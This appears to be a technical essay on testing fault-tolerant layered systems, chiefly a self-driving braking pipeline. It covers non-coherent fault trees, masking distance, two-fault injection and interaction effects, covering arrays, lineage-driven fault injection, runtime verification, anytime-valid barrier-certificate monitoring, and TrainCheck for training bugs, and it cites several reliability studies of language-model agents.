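A fault tree that uses only "and" and "or" gates is coherent, which means that adding a fault can never turn a failure back into a success. This is reasonable for parts that break, but not for faults that cancel, such as an estimator that doubles distances and a planner that halves them. Suppose the car must brake with the right force. Either fault alone violates this requirement, so each is a cut set by itself. A coherent tree must then also count the two together as a failure, although the car brakes correctly with both faults.

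A non-coherent tree adds "not":

failure = (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The tree now shows that correct braking has two possible explanations, no faults or both.

The difference hardly matters for rare, independent hardware failures. If A and B each have a probability of 0.01, the coherent tree gives a failure probability of 0.0199 and the non-coherent one gives 0.0198. Software defects are different because they can be present all the time. If an engineer is 90% sure that each defect is present, and the two judgements are independent, the coherent tree gives 0.99 and the non-coherent one gives 0.18.

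AADL's error annex can express such conditions, because a rule can require an error at one input and no error at another. But engineers can write the rule only if they already know that the faults might cancel. They also need separate error types for "doubled" and "halved", since two values that are merely "wrong" rarely cancel.

### Masking distance

Engineers can ask how many faults a design can hide in the worst case, instead of listing combinations. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* treats this question as a game between a refuter and a verifier. It uses a fault-free model of the specification and a model of the design in which faults can occur.

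1. The refuter chooses a step in either model.
2. If it is a normal step, the verifier must make the same step in the other model.
3. If it is a fault, the verifier leaves the specification unchanged, as if users would notice nothing.
4. The refuter wins on reaching a step that the verifier can't match.

If the refuter can force a win, the result is

masking distance = 1 / (1 + smallest number of faults with which the refuter can force a win).

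The distance is 0 if the refuter can never force a win, and 1 if the design differs from the specification even without a fault.

Suppose a memory stores one bit in three cells and reads the majority value. It starts with 000. One fault changes this to 001, which still reads as 0. A second changes it to 011, which reads as 1, violating the specification. The refuter needs two faults to cause this error, so the distance is 1/3. With nine cells, it needs five faults and the distance is 1/6. The researchers' tool took less than a second for three cells but about 35 minutes for nine, so large designs need a simplified model.

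The driving system also has a distance of 1/3 if its specification only forbids collisions, because its smallest cut sets contain two faults. If the specification requires the car to brake exactly as a fault-free car would, a single wrong distance value that triggers the monitor visibly changes the braking, so the distance is 1/2. Neither figure reflects how likely the faults are, so a design that needs two common faults to fail gets the same score as one that needs two rare ones.

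### Shared causes

Counting faults can also mislead if one cause produces several of them. Suppose the estimator gives a dangerously wrong distance on one drive in 1,000, and the monitor independently fails on one in 1,000. Both fail on about one drive in a million. Now suppose the monitor uses the estimator's camera instead of its own radar, and dirt on the lens makes both fail on one drive in 10,000. The combined failure becomes about 100 times as frequent, and dirt alone is a cut set.

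Engineers need to add such causes to the architecture model. AADL tools can trace errors through the processors that run each program as well as through data connections. This helps when two programs look redundant on a diagram but share a processor. For causes that the architecture doesn't already show, engineers can define their own propagation paths.

Training data can cause errors in two layers at once. The dataset isn't physically connected to the car, but if it contains hardly any cyclists at dusk, both the estimator and a learned monitor could miss the same cyclist. Engineers could represent the dataset as a component and draw a path from it to both layers. When the layers share such a dataset, the covariance in Popov and Strigini's model is likely to be positive, so engineers shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both layers fail together.

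In EAST-ADL, an architecture language for road vehicles, an error model can treat an internal fault as masked, but it assumes that a mistake in design or implementation (a "process fault") causes every failure the engineers have defined for the component. This assumption is pessimistic for a gap in the training data, but a sensible starting point when nobody knows whether the monitor has the same gap.

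ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, extends this kind of analysis to learned components. It covers hazards from inadequate model outputs as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors, so the analysis includes an estimator that doubles distances even if its code and hardware work as intended. Developers who follow the specification select both the AI technology and architectural measures such as redundancy and monitoring, and carry out a safety analysis of the AI system.

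### Missing error types and changing inputs

The results depend on the list of error types. The driving example left out distance estimates that are too short, which make the car brake too hard. The monitor can add braking but never reduces it, so it doesn't stop this error. If engineers add "too short" for the estimator and filter and "too hard" for the planner, they find three single faults that reach the brakes while the monitor is working. These faults could cause a collision from behind, but they wouldn't make the car hit the vehicle ahead.

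FPTC also assumes that a component always responds to a given type of input in the same way. Gallina and colleagues replace this assumption with degrees of belief between 0 and 1. In their example, the belief that a sender produces late messages is 0.5, and the belief that it produces incomplete ones is 0.65. The belief that the receiver turns incomplete messages into late ones is 0.75. They take the lowest value along each route and the highest across routes, so the belief that the final message is late is max(0.5, min(0.65, 0.75)) = 0.65. These values can record an engineer's uncertainty, but they aren't probabilities and shouldn't be compared with a target failure rate.

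Learned models cause a more basic difficulty. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out that data essentially determines how a learned model behaves, whereas instructions determine how conventional software behaves. Engineers can therefore derive the planner's rules by reading its code, but not the estimator's.

The estimator's error rate also depends on the conditions people drive in. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's error rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs in use. Suppose the estimator is wrong on 5% of night images and 0.1% of day images. If 10% of images come from night drives, its overall error rate is 0.59%. If half do, the same model has an error rate of 2.55%. A rule such as "estimator: * → wrong"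 holds in both cases, but any probability attached to it has to change.

### Choosing boundaries and pairs

The analysis still gives engineers a useful order of work. The table ranks each boundary by how many of the nine original errors it reveals beyond those already revealed at higher-ranked boundaries.

| Rank | Boundary to observe | Errors that cross it | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
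| 1 | Planner to monitor | 8 of 9 | A working monitor stops all eight |
| 2 | Estimator to filter | 3 of 9 | Only here is a missing distance from the estimator visible |
| 3 | Filter to planner | 5 of 9 | Helps to locate the faulty layer |

The top two boundaries together cover all nine errors. None of the three boundaries shows whether the monitor works, although the monitor's failure is part of all eight dangerous pairs. Engineers should therefore also record the monitor's own radar readings.

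For the pairs, it makes sense to start with those that could have a shared cause, since these may occur far more often than the separate failure rates suggest. One possible order for the driving system is:

| Rank | Pair to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimator overstates distance, monitor misses the vehicle | Heavy snow or shared training data could cause both |
| 2 | Estimator is late, monitor doesn't respond | An overloaded shared processor could cause both |
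| 3 | Planner brakes too weakly, monitor misses the vehicle | No later layer can correct the braking |
| 4 | Estimator doubles distances, planner halves them | Each fault hides the other |

The two faults that cancel each other need to be tested separately as well as together, because the car should brake correctly when both are present.

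## Injecting two faults at a time

The pairs from an architecture analysis are only candidates. Engineers can check them by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing faults and observing how the system responds. For faults A and B, they need four sets of runs: one with no fault, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. Then

interaction = both − A − B + none,

where each term is the failure rate in one set of runs. If each fault simply added its own failures, the rate with both would be A + B − none. The interaction is the difference between the real result and that sum. The table gives two examples, in failures per 1,000 runs.

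| Pair | No fault | Only A | Only B | Both | Expected sum | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 2 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 5 | +175 |
| Masking | 2 | 120 | 5 | 10 | 123 | −113 |

In the compounding pair, each fault alone adds only one or two failures, so testing one fault at a time would not reveal the 180. In the masking pair, fault A adds 118 failures alone but only 5 when B is already present. If B is an old defect in the installed software, a team that injects A will conclude that the system tolerates A well. With 1,000 runs in each set, chance would typically change these interactions by 11 to 13, so both are much too large to be explained by chance.

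The earlier braking examples fit the same formula. Doubled distances and a weak braking limit cause a collision only when combined, so the results are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction is +1. If the car must stop 5 m short, doubling the distance and halving it each violate the requirement alone but not together, so the results are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is −2.

The formula is misleading when failure rates are high. If A alone causes 700 failures per 1,000 runs and B alone causes 600, the two together can't cause 1,300. If they act independently, they would cause 880, and the formula would give an interaction of −420 even though neither fault masks the other. Engineers should then compare the result with 880 instead of the sum. They should also use the same scenarios and random seeds in all four sets, as in paired replay, so that differences in traffic aren't mistaken for effects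 of the faults.

### Disabling or delaying the monitor

All eight dangerous pairs in the driving system include a failed monitor. If the monitor works in every test, engineers learn little else, so they should make a disabled monitor one of the two injected faults.

Tests should also cover a monitor that acts late. The table gives the final gap for the earlier approach at 15 m/s towards a vehicle 30 m away, with a monitor that brakes fully when full braking would leave a gap of 2 m.

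| Monitor | Correct distances | Doubled distances |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 5 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.2 seconds late | 5 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.3 seconds late | 5 m | 0.9 m |
| Disabled | 5 m | 0.7 m |

Jha and colleagues counted a gap under 1 m as a hazard. By that definition, the doubled distances and the 0.3-second delay are each harmless alone but hazardous together. A startup self-test would probably detect a dead monitor but might miss one that is only slightly slow.

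Some safeguards are less obvious than an emergency-braking monitor. When Jha and colleagues removed obstacles from the output of NVIDIA's driving software, a separate neural network that detected drivable space helped keep the car safe. Baidu's software, which had no such network, was more vulnerable. An engineer testing the NVIDIA software would need to disable that network to find out how much the rest of the system depends on it.

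*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) combines injected faults with missing safeguards in the runtime of a language-model agent. Suppose an agent updates a support ticket and the runtime crashes before it receives confirmation. If it repeats the request, the update may happen twice. The full runtime records each action before sending it, attaches an identifier that lets the target reject repeats, and checks with the target after a crash. Three simpler versions lack these safeguards.

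Without faults, all four versions completed 1,000 of 1,000 operations. When Xu injected crashes or repeated requests, the full version duplicated an action in 0 of 200 trials, while each of the three simpler versions did so in 117 of 200. Xu recorded whether the fault-free runs succeeded but did not check them for duplicates. If none of them contained a duplicate, the interaction is +585 per 1,000 trials.

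The result also depends on which failures engineers count. When Xu removed only the check with the target, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. Someone who counted only duplicates would have found no interaction. The trials reused 24 constructed cases, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of distinct cases would be, though the differences are large.

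### The cost of testing every pair

A system with 200 places to inject a fault has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of places. Testing each pair 30 times takes 597,000 runs. The runs with one fault or none add only about 6,000, because they can be reused across pairs. At five minutes per run, about what Jha and colleagues needed for some of their simulations, one simulator would need 5.7 years.

Thirty runs aren't many, either. They give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure if the pair of faults causes a failure in one run in ten, but only a 26% chance if it causes one in a hundred.

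The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to choose pairs by analyzing the architecture. The driving system's eight dangerous pairs need only 240 runs. If 5 of the 200 places in the larger system are safeguards, 985 pairs include at least one safeguard, and testing them takes 29,550 runs, about 5% of the total. This would miss failures caused by two faults outside the safeguards, so engineers might also test a random sample of the remaining pairs.

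### Covering arrays and masked combinations

Engineers can also test several pairs in the same run by using a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two variables appears at least once. Small combinations are a sensible priority. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) reports that in empirical studies, most software interaction faults involved one or two variables, and no reported failure involved more than six.

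Three faults that can each be on or off have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

The saving grows quickly, and 11 tests are enough for 200 faults. One test contains no faults, and each fault is active in a different set of six of the other ten tests. There are 210 such sets, and any two of them overlap, so every pair of faults occurs together in at least one test. However, each of the ten tests would contain about 120 faults, and nobody could work out why the car failed. Covering arrays are more useful for ordinary settings such as weather and speed, or with a limit on the faults per run. With five faults per run, each run covers ten pairs, so engineers need at least 1,990 different runs to cover every pair, or about 60,000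 runs if they repeat each one 30 times.

Even a few faults per run can hide each other. Suppose fault A in the table crashes the program at startup. Tests 3 and 4 then end before B or C can have any effect. The array nominally covers B without C and C without B, but neither combination has been tested. *Identifying Failure-Causing Schemas in the Presence of Multiple Faults* (2018) found that such masking also misleads methods for finding which combination caused a failure, since most assume the program has only one fault.

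An adaptive method reschedules the lost combinations:

1. Record which settings actually took effect in each run.
2. Identify what stopped the run early, in this case A.
3. Put the lost combinations into new tests without A. Here, one test has only B and another has only C.
4. Repeat until every combination has run or is impossible to test.

Engineers cannot test pairs that include A until someone fixes the crash. If A is an injected fault, however, they can inject it later in the run, after B or C has taken effect.

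### Choosing faults with a model of the system

The statistical model that Jha and colleagues used to choose faults was a Bayesian network, which describes how variables influence each other. Their 2019 tool, DriveFI, worked as follows:

1. The car drove without faults while the tool recorded the software's variables for every camera frame.
2. For each frame and each of 41 fault types, the tool set one variable in the network to a corrupted value and estimated the car's next speed and position.
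3. It subtracted the car's stopping distance from the free distance around it. A positive result meant that the car was safe.
4. If the result was positive without the fault but not with it, the tool injected that fault in the full simulator.

One scenario had 2,400 frames and therefore 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. Selecting faults took less than 4 hours, and simulating the selected ones took about 54 more. The paper's claim of a 3,690-fold speed-up counts only the selection time. The hazards came from 68 of 7,200 frames, such as those in which the software first detected a pedestrian or the car began to brake.

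Random injection found no hazards in about 5,000 experiments, but the comparison with the Bayesian search is not clear-cut. The search selected faults from a list of 295,200 across three scenarios, and those faults caused 460 hazards, or about one for every 640 faults on the list. Drawing 5,000 faults at random from the same list should have found about eight hazards. But the random experiments appear to include 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor running NVIDIA's software, whereas the Bayesian search used Baidu's. The selection was still impressive, because 82% of the faults it chose caused a hazard.

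DriveFI's search selected single faults. In the experiments with "multiple faults", the researchers corrupted outputs in 10 to 100 consecutive frames. To look for compounded failures, engineers could keep a pair of faults if the predicted result stays positive with each fault alone but not with both. One scenario has about 4.8 billion pairs, but only about 2 million if both faults must occur in the same frame.

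The network might not predict those pairs well. It estimates each variable as a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus random variation. That works for two errors that both make the car accelerate, but the network would probably miss a pair in which one fault disables a monitor that never had to act in the training data.

Two later studies of Baidu's software also searched for harmful conditions, using fuzzing, which repeatedly alters a test and keeps the most promising versions. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) looked for scenes that the software perceived poorly and traced the effects through later modules. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) looked for sensor faults that the software could not tolerate when it combined camera and lidar data.

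*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes an injector that looks practical for testing pairs of faults. It sits between the modules of an autonomous racing car, receives their messages, and passes them on with or without changes. One configuration file can list several connections, so engineers could corrupt two of them in the same run without modifying the modules.

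### Reasoning backwards from success

*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that starts with a good outcome and works backwards to the faults that could have prevented it. Suppose a saved file survives because two computers each hold a copy. Losing one copy can't destroy the file, so the useful test is to lose both. In general, a solver looks for sets of faults that would break every known way of reaching the outcome. Engineers then inject those faults to see whether the outcome fails.

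Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, adapted this method to Netflix. One of their targets was the request that loads the first list of videos when somebody opens the app. The system normally got this list from a cache. When the tool made the cache fail, the app still loaded, because other services built the list again. In simplified form, the tool had learned that

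list loads = cache works OR (list builder works AND group service works).

It would therefore not fail the cache alone again. The next tests would fail the cache together with either the list builder or the group service. A harmless fault is useful because it reveals the layer that masked it, and that layer becomes the target for the second fault.

The tool covered the request in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which needed a combination of faults. Alvaro and colleagues compare this with roughly 2¹⁰⁰ possible experiments, a number that includes combinations of every size. A hundred injection points have only 4,950 pairs, so the tool ran about 25 times fewer experiments than testing every pair would require. That is still a substantial reduction, and the method can also test combinations of more than two faults.

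Some injected faults also broke the system that reported errors from users' devices, so the worst faults could have looked harmless. The team therefore treated a missing report as a failure until someone had investigated it.

The method is based on whether a service contributes to an outcome, so it suits crashes better than wrong values. A distance estimator that doubles every distance still contributes, so engineers would have to add "correct distance" as a separate condition.

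### Injecting the second fault during recovery

Real failures also show why the fallback is a good place for the second fault. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, which store or process data across many computers. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software had detected a non-fatal error but handled it incorrectly.

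In one case, the database HBase was splitting a large section of a table in two. After it removed the old section's record, the file system reported an error. The error handler only logged a message, so the database never created the new sections and lost the data. The defect in the handler was dormant until a file-system error occurred, and even a minor error could trigger it. The developers fixed the handler by making it retry the split.

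Many of the handlers contained simple mistakes. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error, shut down the whole system unnecessarily, or contained a note that it was unfinished. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty part of the handler would have exposed the defect. These systems had already gone through unit tests and random error injection. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler and building a test that reaches it. Their sample leaves out errors that the software handled correctly, so the 92% doesn't mean that most handlers are faulty.

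Engineers can expose a defect already in a handler by injecting only the error that triggers the handler, but to test whether the handler copes with a further fault, they have to inject that fault while the handler is running. Suppose a drive lasts 600 seconds and the software takes 2 seconds to recover from a lost camera. A second fault injected at a random moment has a 1-in-300 chance of occurring during the recovery. Over 30 runs, the chance of this happening at least once is only about 10%. The start of recovery should therefore trigger the second injection.

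"Recovery" has to include the whole time the system depends on a fallback, which was more than four years on the Boeing 777. The order of the two faults can matter too. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. Testing each pair in both orders doubles the number of two-fault runs, which is another reason to choose the pairs carefully.

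### Studies of language-model agents

Several recent studies inject more than one fault into a language-model agent's run, but that isn't always enough to measure how the faults interact. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each eligible tool step a chance of a fault, such as a timeout or outdated data. With a 30% chance per step, a task with five such steps has a 47% chance of at least two faults. The random schedule also appears to include recovery attempts, which is useful. But to measure the interaction between two particular faults, researchers would have to separate the runs with neither fault, each fault alone, and both.

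*ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a design closer to the four sets of runs. It combines two rates of tool faults, 0% and 20%, with three levels of change to the task, such as rewording or distracting information. The same formula applies, although a changed task isn't a fault in the system. The experiment used 20 tasks with two trials each, or 40 runs per combination. If the agent succeeds about 80% of the time, chance would typically move the measured interaction by about 13 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a very large interaction.

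Xu's study is the clearest example of a fault combined with a missing safeguard. The experiment on silent API failures has a similar structure, because it tested faulty servers with and without the harness's protection.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in a single model weight and leaves the runtime, tools and environment free of faults. Because the faults are only in the model, its 6,814 runs can't show whether a faulty model and a faulty runtime make each other worse. *AgentCheck* (2026) seems to apply one selected fault at a time to tool responses. On average, its five agent set-ups passed 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the data was bad. Bad data and a disabled data check would be a good pair of faults to inject together.

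Tools for such experiments already exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that applies fault-injection rules at model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It marks each injected fault in the record of the run, so engineers can confirm that both faults took effect.

### How well injected faults represent real ones

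Fault injection can estimate how often a system fails when both faults are present, but not how often that happens in real use:

P(failure from the pair) = P(both faults present) × P(failure when both are present).

Injection measures only the second factor. In the earlier example, dirt on a shared camera lens made the first factor about 100 times as large, but an injection test would give the same result whether or not the two layers shared a camera.

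Injecting an error near the system's output can also make the original fault seem more dangerous than it is. When Jha and colleagues flipped bits in the graphics processor, only 1.9% of the faults changed the final control commands, and none caused a hazard. Their Bayesian search instead corrupted the outputs of software modules. Its 82% hazard rate applies to faults that have already produced a particular wrong output at a dangerous moment, so it would greatly overstate the risk from a random bit flip.

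Injected faults also need realistic effects. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injector that sends an agent's call to the wrong tool. The wrong tool must behave differently from the intended one, since otherwise the injection might change nothing. Xu stopped real processes and caused errors in real code, but notes that this isn't equivalent to a power cut or a hardware failure.

Faults in learned models are harder to imitate. A simple injected fault might double every distance, but a real estimator might make that mistake only for dark vehicles in fog. Engineers can get closer by recording the estimator's actual errors and replaying them in matching scenes. The monitor's own sensor data must include the same fog, because in clear weather the monitor may catch an error that it would miss in fog.

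## Checking each boundary while the system runs

Fault injection covers only the faults that engineers think of. Runtime verification can find others during ordinary use by checking the events in a running system against a written requirement. Bollig (2026) notes in *Runtime Verification* that this works even without a model of the system, so it suits a learned distance estimator.

The requirement covers a sequence of events. Suppose the tracking filter may replace the estimator's distance with its own prediction for at most three images in a row. An observing monitor for this rule can be a finite-state machine, as in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019):

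1. The count starts at 0.
2. Each prediction adds 1.
3. A measured distance resets the count to 0.
4. A fourth prediction in a row moves the machine to a "violated" state, where it stays.

After each event, the monitor gives a verdict of "true", "false" or "not yet known". According to *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), the verdict can be "true" or "false" only if no later event could change it. The verdict on the filter's rule is therefore "not yet known" while the filter follows the rule, and "false" from the fourth prediction onwards. It can't become "true" while the car is still driving, because the next four images could all need predictions.

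Whether a monitor can detect a violation depends on how the requirement is worded. If the requirement is "After rejecting a distance, the filter eventually accepts another", the filter could reject everything for an hour without violating it, because an acceptable distance could still arrive later. If the requirement sets a limit of 0.3 seconds, the monitor can check whether each rejection was followed by an acceptance in time.

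### A requirement for each boundary

The table gives one requirement for each boundary in the driving system. In this example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the stationary vehicle is 30 m away, and the emergency-braking monitor has its own radar. The last two columns show the results for a single reading of 60 m and for an estimator that doubles every distance.

| Boundary | Requirement | One reading of 60 m | All distances doubled |
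|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator to filter | A distance arrives at least every 0.2 s and is within 5 m of the radar's | Violated | Violated |
| Filter to planner | No more than three predictions in a row | Met | Met |
| Planner to monitor | Requested braking is within 1 m/s² of what the braking rule gives for the radar's distance | Met | Violated |
| Monitor to brakes | Full braking starts within 0.1 s if it would otherwise leave a gap under 2 m | Met | Met |

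An engineer who records only the brakes finds no violation in either case. The single bad reading does not change the brake record. Bollig shows that no observer can diagnose a fault if the faulty and healthy runs produce identical observations. Recording the distance before it enters the filter would help, but better analysis of the brake data would not.

Doubling the distances changes the brake record, but every value in it is still permitted. Recording the planner's request before the emergency-braking monitor can override it exposes the fault on the first image, when the planner requests braking of 2.0 m/s² instead of 4.5 m/s². The monitor overrides the request more than a second later.

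These checks need only the values that pass between layers. This is useful because companies that assemble autonomous systems often buy learned components without access to their training data or weights, as Sharifi and colleagues point out. However, a disagreement between the estimator and the radar doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### Corrections as evidence

Every retry, fallback, rejected value and override is a sign that one layer handled a problem in another. A single one may mean nothing, but a change in how often they occur is a reason to investigate.

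Suppose a small fleet normally makes 20 corrections a day. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. An alarm limit three standard deviations above the mean is

20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4,

so the alarm goes off at 34 corrections. On a normal day, the chance of reaching 34 is about 0.27%, or roughly one false alarm a year. If a new model doubles the rate to 40, the chart has about an 85% chance of detecting it on the first day. If the rate rises only to 25, the chance is 5% a day, and the alarm takes 20 days on average.

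The chart also needs a lower limit. Three standard deviations below the mean is 6.6, so a count of 6 or fewer should raise an alarm too. A count that low may mean that the estimator has improved, or that the filter has stopped logging its rejections.

Corrections often come in groups, which makes this limit too strict. If they arrive in groups of five, with four groups on an average day, the mean daily count is still 20 but the standard deviation is 10. The count would reach 34 on about one normal day in nine. Engineers can count each group as one event or estimate the spread from past data. They should also divide the count by distance driven, since a fleet that drives twice as far will make about twice as many corrections.

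Each type of correction needs its own chart. If overrides rise from one a day to six, total corrections rise only from 20 to 25, well below their limit, but six is above the separate limit of four for overrides. An alarm also helps little if nobody has to respond to it, as with the Boeing 777's maintenance message.

### Alarms that remain valid under continuous checking

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A 0.27% chance each day becomes about 63% over a year. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps the chance of any false alarm during a run below a chosen limit, even if the monitor checks at every step.

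A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state of a system a number. It must meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its present value.

If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. A robot that starts at B = 0.05 then has at least a 95% chance of staying safe. But when engineers train B on data, the third condition may not hold from the start, or may stop holding when the robot or its surroundings change.

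The monitor tests the third condition by keeping a score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in B).

λ works like the size of a bet that B will rise. The monitor sets λ before B changes and keeps it small enough that the score can't become negative. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the score by 1.1, and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.9.

If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so neither does the score. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. Because the limit applies to the highest score in the whole run, extra checks don't weaken it. The score restarts with each run, though, so 1,000 runs could produce up to 50 false alarms on average.

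Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm controlled by a learned policy that takes camera images and instructions as input. The arm had three tasks, including putting a bowl on a plate. In 180 runs, they added faults that rotated the arm's movement commands or pushed its hand with a constant force. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. When the alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

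The researchers also varied the threshold during the run. A lower threshold at the start gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee. The table uses α = 10%, and the 27% comes from their formula.

| Response to alarm | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83 of 180 | 12 of 180 |
| Stop, lower threshold at first | 27% | 19 of 180 | 10 of 180 |
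| Stop, constant threshold | 10% | 40 of 180 | 10 of 180 |
| Stop, higher threshold at first | 10% | 65 of 180 | 12 of 180 |

The best safety result therefore came with the weakest guarantee. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm at any setting, but with so few runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but it does not mean the arm will leave the workspace. At the most sensitive setting, 137 of the faulty runs raised an alarm, at least 54 more than would have become unsafe without a stop. Other runs became unsafe too quickly for the score to build up. In some of these, the arm left the workspace in 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds.

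Stopping the arm also left the task unfinished. When the researchers used data from separate runs to correct the policy's commands, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace only once.

### Checks inferred from healthy runs

Engineers may not know which requirements to write, especially for software as complicated as the code that trains a large model. TrainCheck, a tool from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, infers them from training runs believed to be healthy:

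1. It records function calls and changes to the model and the optimizer, the part of the software that updates the model's weights.
2. It uses templates to propose rules, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this function is always called before that one".
3. It compares the cases in which each rule holds with those in which it fails, and looks for a condition that separates them.
4. It discards any rule for which it can't find such a condition, then checks the remaining rules during new runs.

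The third step matters for faults like one in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 graphics processors. The software split most of the model's layers between processors but kept complete copies of a few small ones. A bug made it limit the size of updates to these layers on only the first processor, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss, the usual measure of training progress, looked normal, and the error went unnoticed for 10 days.

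In a small healthy run, the rule "weights on different processors are equal" failed 38 times for every time it held. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for layers that the software had not split. When the researchers reproduced the bug, this narrower rule detected it in the third training step, one step after the faulty code first took effect.

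Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors that had caused no crash or obvious warning. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the faulty code taking effect. Detectors that monitored measures such as loss and accuracy found only two. One error TrainCheck missed made training stop early because the software had miscalculated the number of steps, and TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary numbers like this. The other affected only the function that saves the model, whose local variables TrainCheck doesn't record.

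This is strong evidence that checks inside the training process can find faults that don't show up in the final scores. But six of the 20 errors came from an earlier study that the researchers had used when designing the tool, so the other 14 are a fairer test. The tool also needs example runs that use the relevant feature. Only one of 15 tutorials for the DeepSpeed library covered the type of model affected by one of the errors, so a random choice of tutorials would usually leave out that type. And if a supposedly healthy run contains a hidden fault, the tool may infer a rule that treats the fault as normal.

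### Finding the layer responsible

When several layers violate their requirements before a failure, the first violation in the log isn't necessarily the cause. Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu (2019), in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, separate two questions about a suspected component or group of components:

- If it had behaved correctly and the others had kept their faults, would the system have met its requirement?
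- If it had kept its fault and the others had behaved correctly, would the system still have failed?

The questions can have different answers. In the earlier example with the emergency-braking monitor disconnected, the estimator doubled every distance, the planner never braked harder than 5 m/s², and the car hit the vehicle ahead.

| Layer | Would correcting it alone prevent the collision? | Would its fault alone cause a collision? |
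|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Yes, the car stops 5 m short | No, the car stops 0.7 m short |
| Planner | Yes, the car stops 0.7 m short | No, the car stops 5 m short |

An investigator who asked only the second question would find neither layer responsible. The answers reverse when the estimator reports an empty road and the planner ignores every distance it receives, because each fault alone causes a collision and correcting only one doesn't prevent it. The first question is more useful for choosing a repair, and the second for finding layers that are dangerous by themselves.

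To answer either question, engineers need a requirement that relates each layer's output to that layer's input. A planner that requests 2.0 m/s² for a vehicle 30 m away violates the boundary requirement in the earlier table. But if the planner received a distance of 60 m, its rule prescribes 2.0 m/s², and only the estimator is at fault.

Engineers can then rerun the drive in a simulator, correcting one layer at a time. To correct the learned estimator, they can replace its output with the simulator's true distances. Editing the distances in the recording isn't enough, because the corrected values would change the braking and therefore every later image.

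### Checking the monitor

A monitor that raises no alarm may have detected no danger, or it may have failed. A self-test can check for failure while the car is parked by feeding the emergency-braking monitor a recording of a dangerous approach and confirming that it requests full braking. The test should also measure the response time, since even a short delay can be dangerous.

A self-test at startup can't detect a monitor that fails during the drive. Engineers can detect this failure with a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals. If three heartbeats in a row are missing, the car can slow down and warn the driver. The code that performs the safety check should send the heartbeat itself and include the time of the latest radar reading. If a separate timer sends it, the messages can continue after the check has frozen.

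Neither method helps if the monitor works as designed but receives the same wrong data as the layer it checks. In the robot-arm experiment, the policy used camera images while the monitor used the positions and speeds of the joints and objects, so a dirty lens would not have misled both. A simulator provides the object positions directly, but a real robot would have to measure them, perhaps with the same camera.

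The monitors that observe the boundaries also need testing. Engineers can insert a known bad value during a test drive, such as a single distance of 60 m, and confirm that the count of rejected values rises by exactly one.

### What the checks cost

Frequent checking can produce regular false alarms even when each check is very rarely wrong. Checking four requirements ten times a second makes 144,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million checks produces a false alarm about every seven hours. False alarms also take time to sort through. In one real investigation with TrainCheck, 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant, although many followed patterns that the researchers could dismiss quickly.

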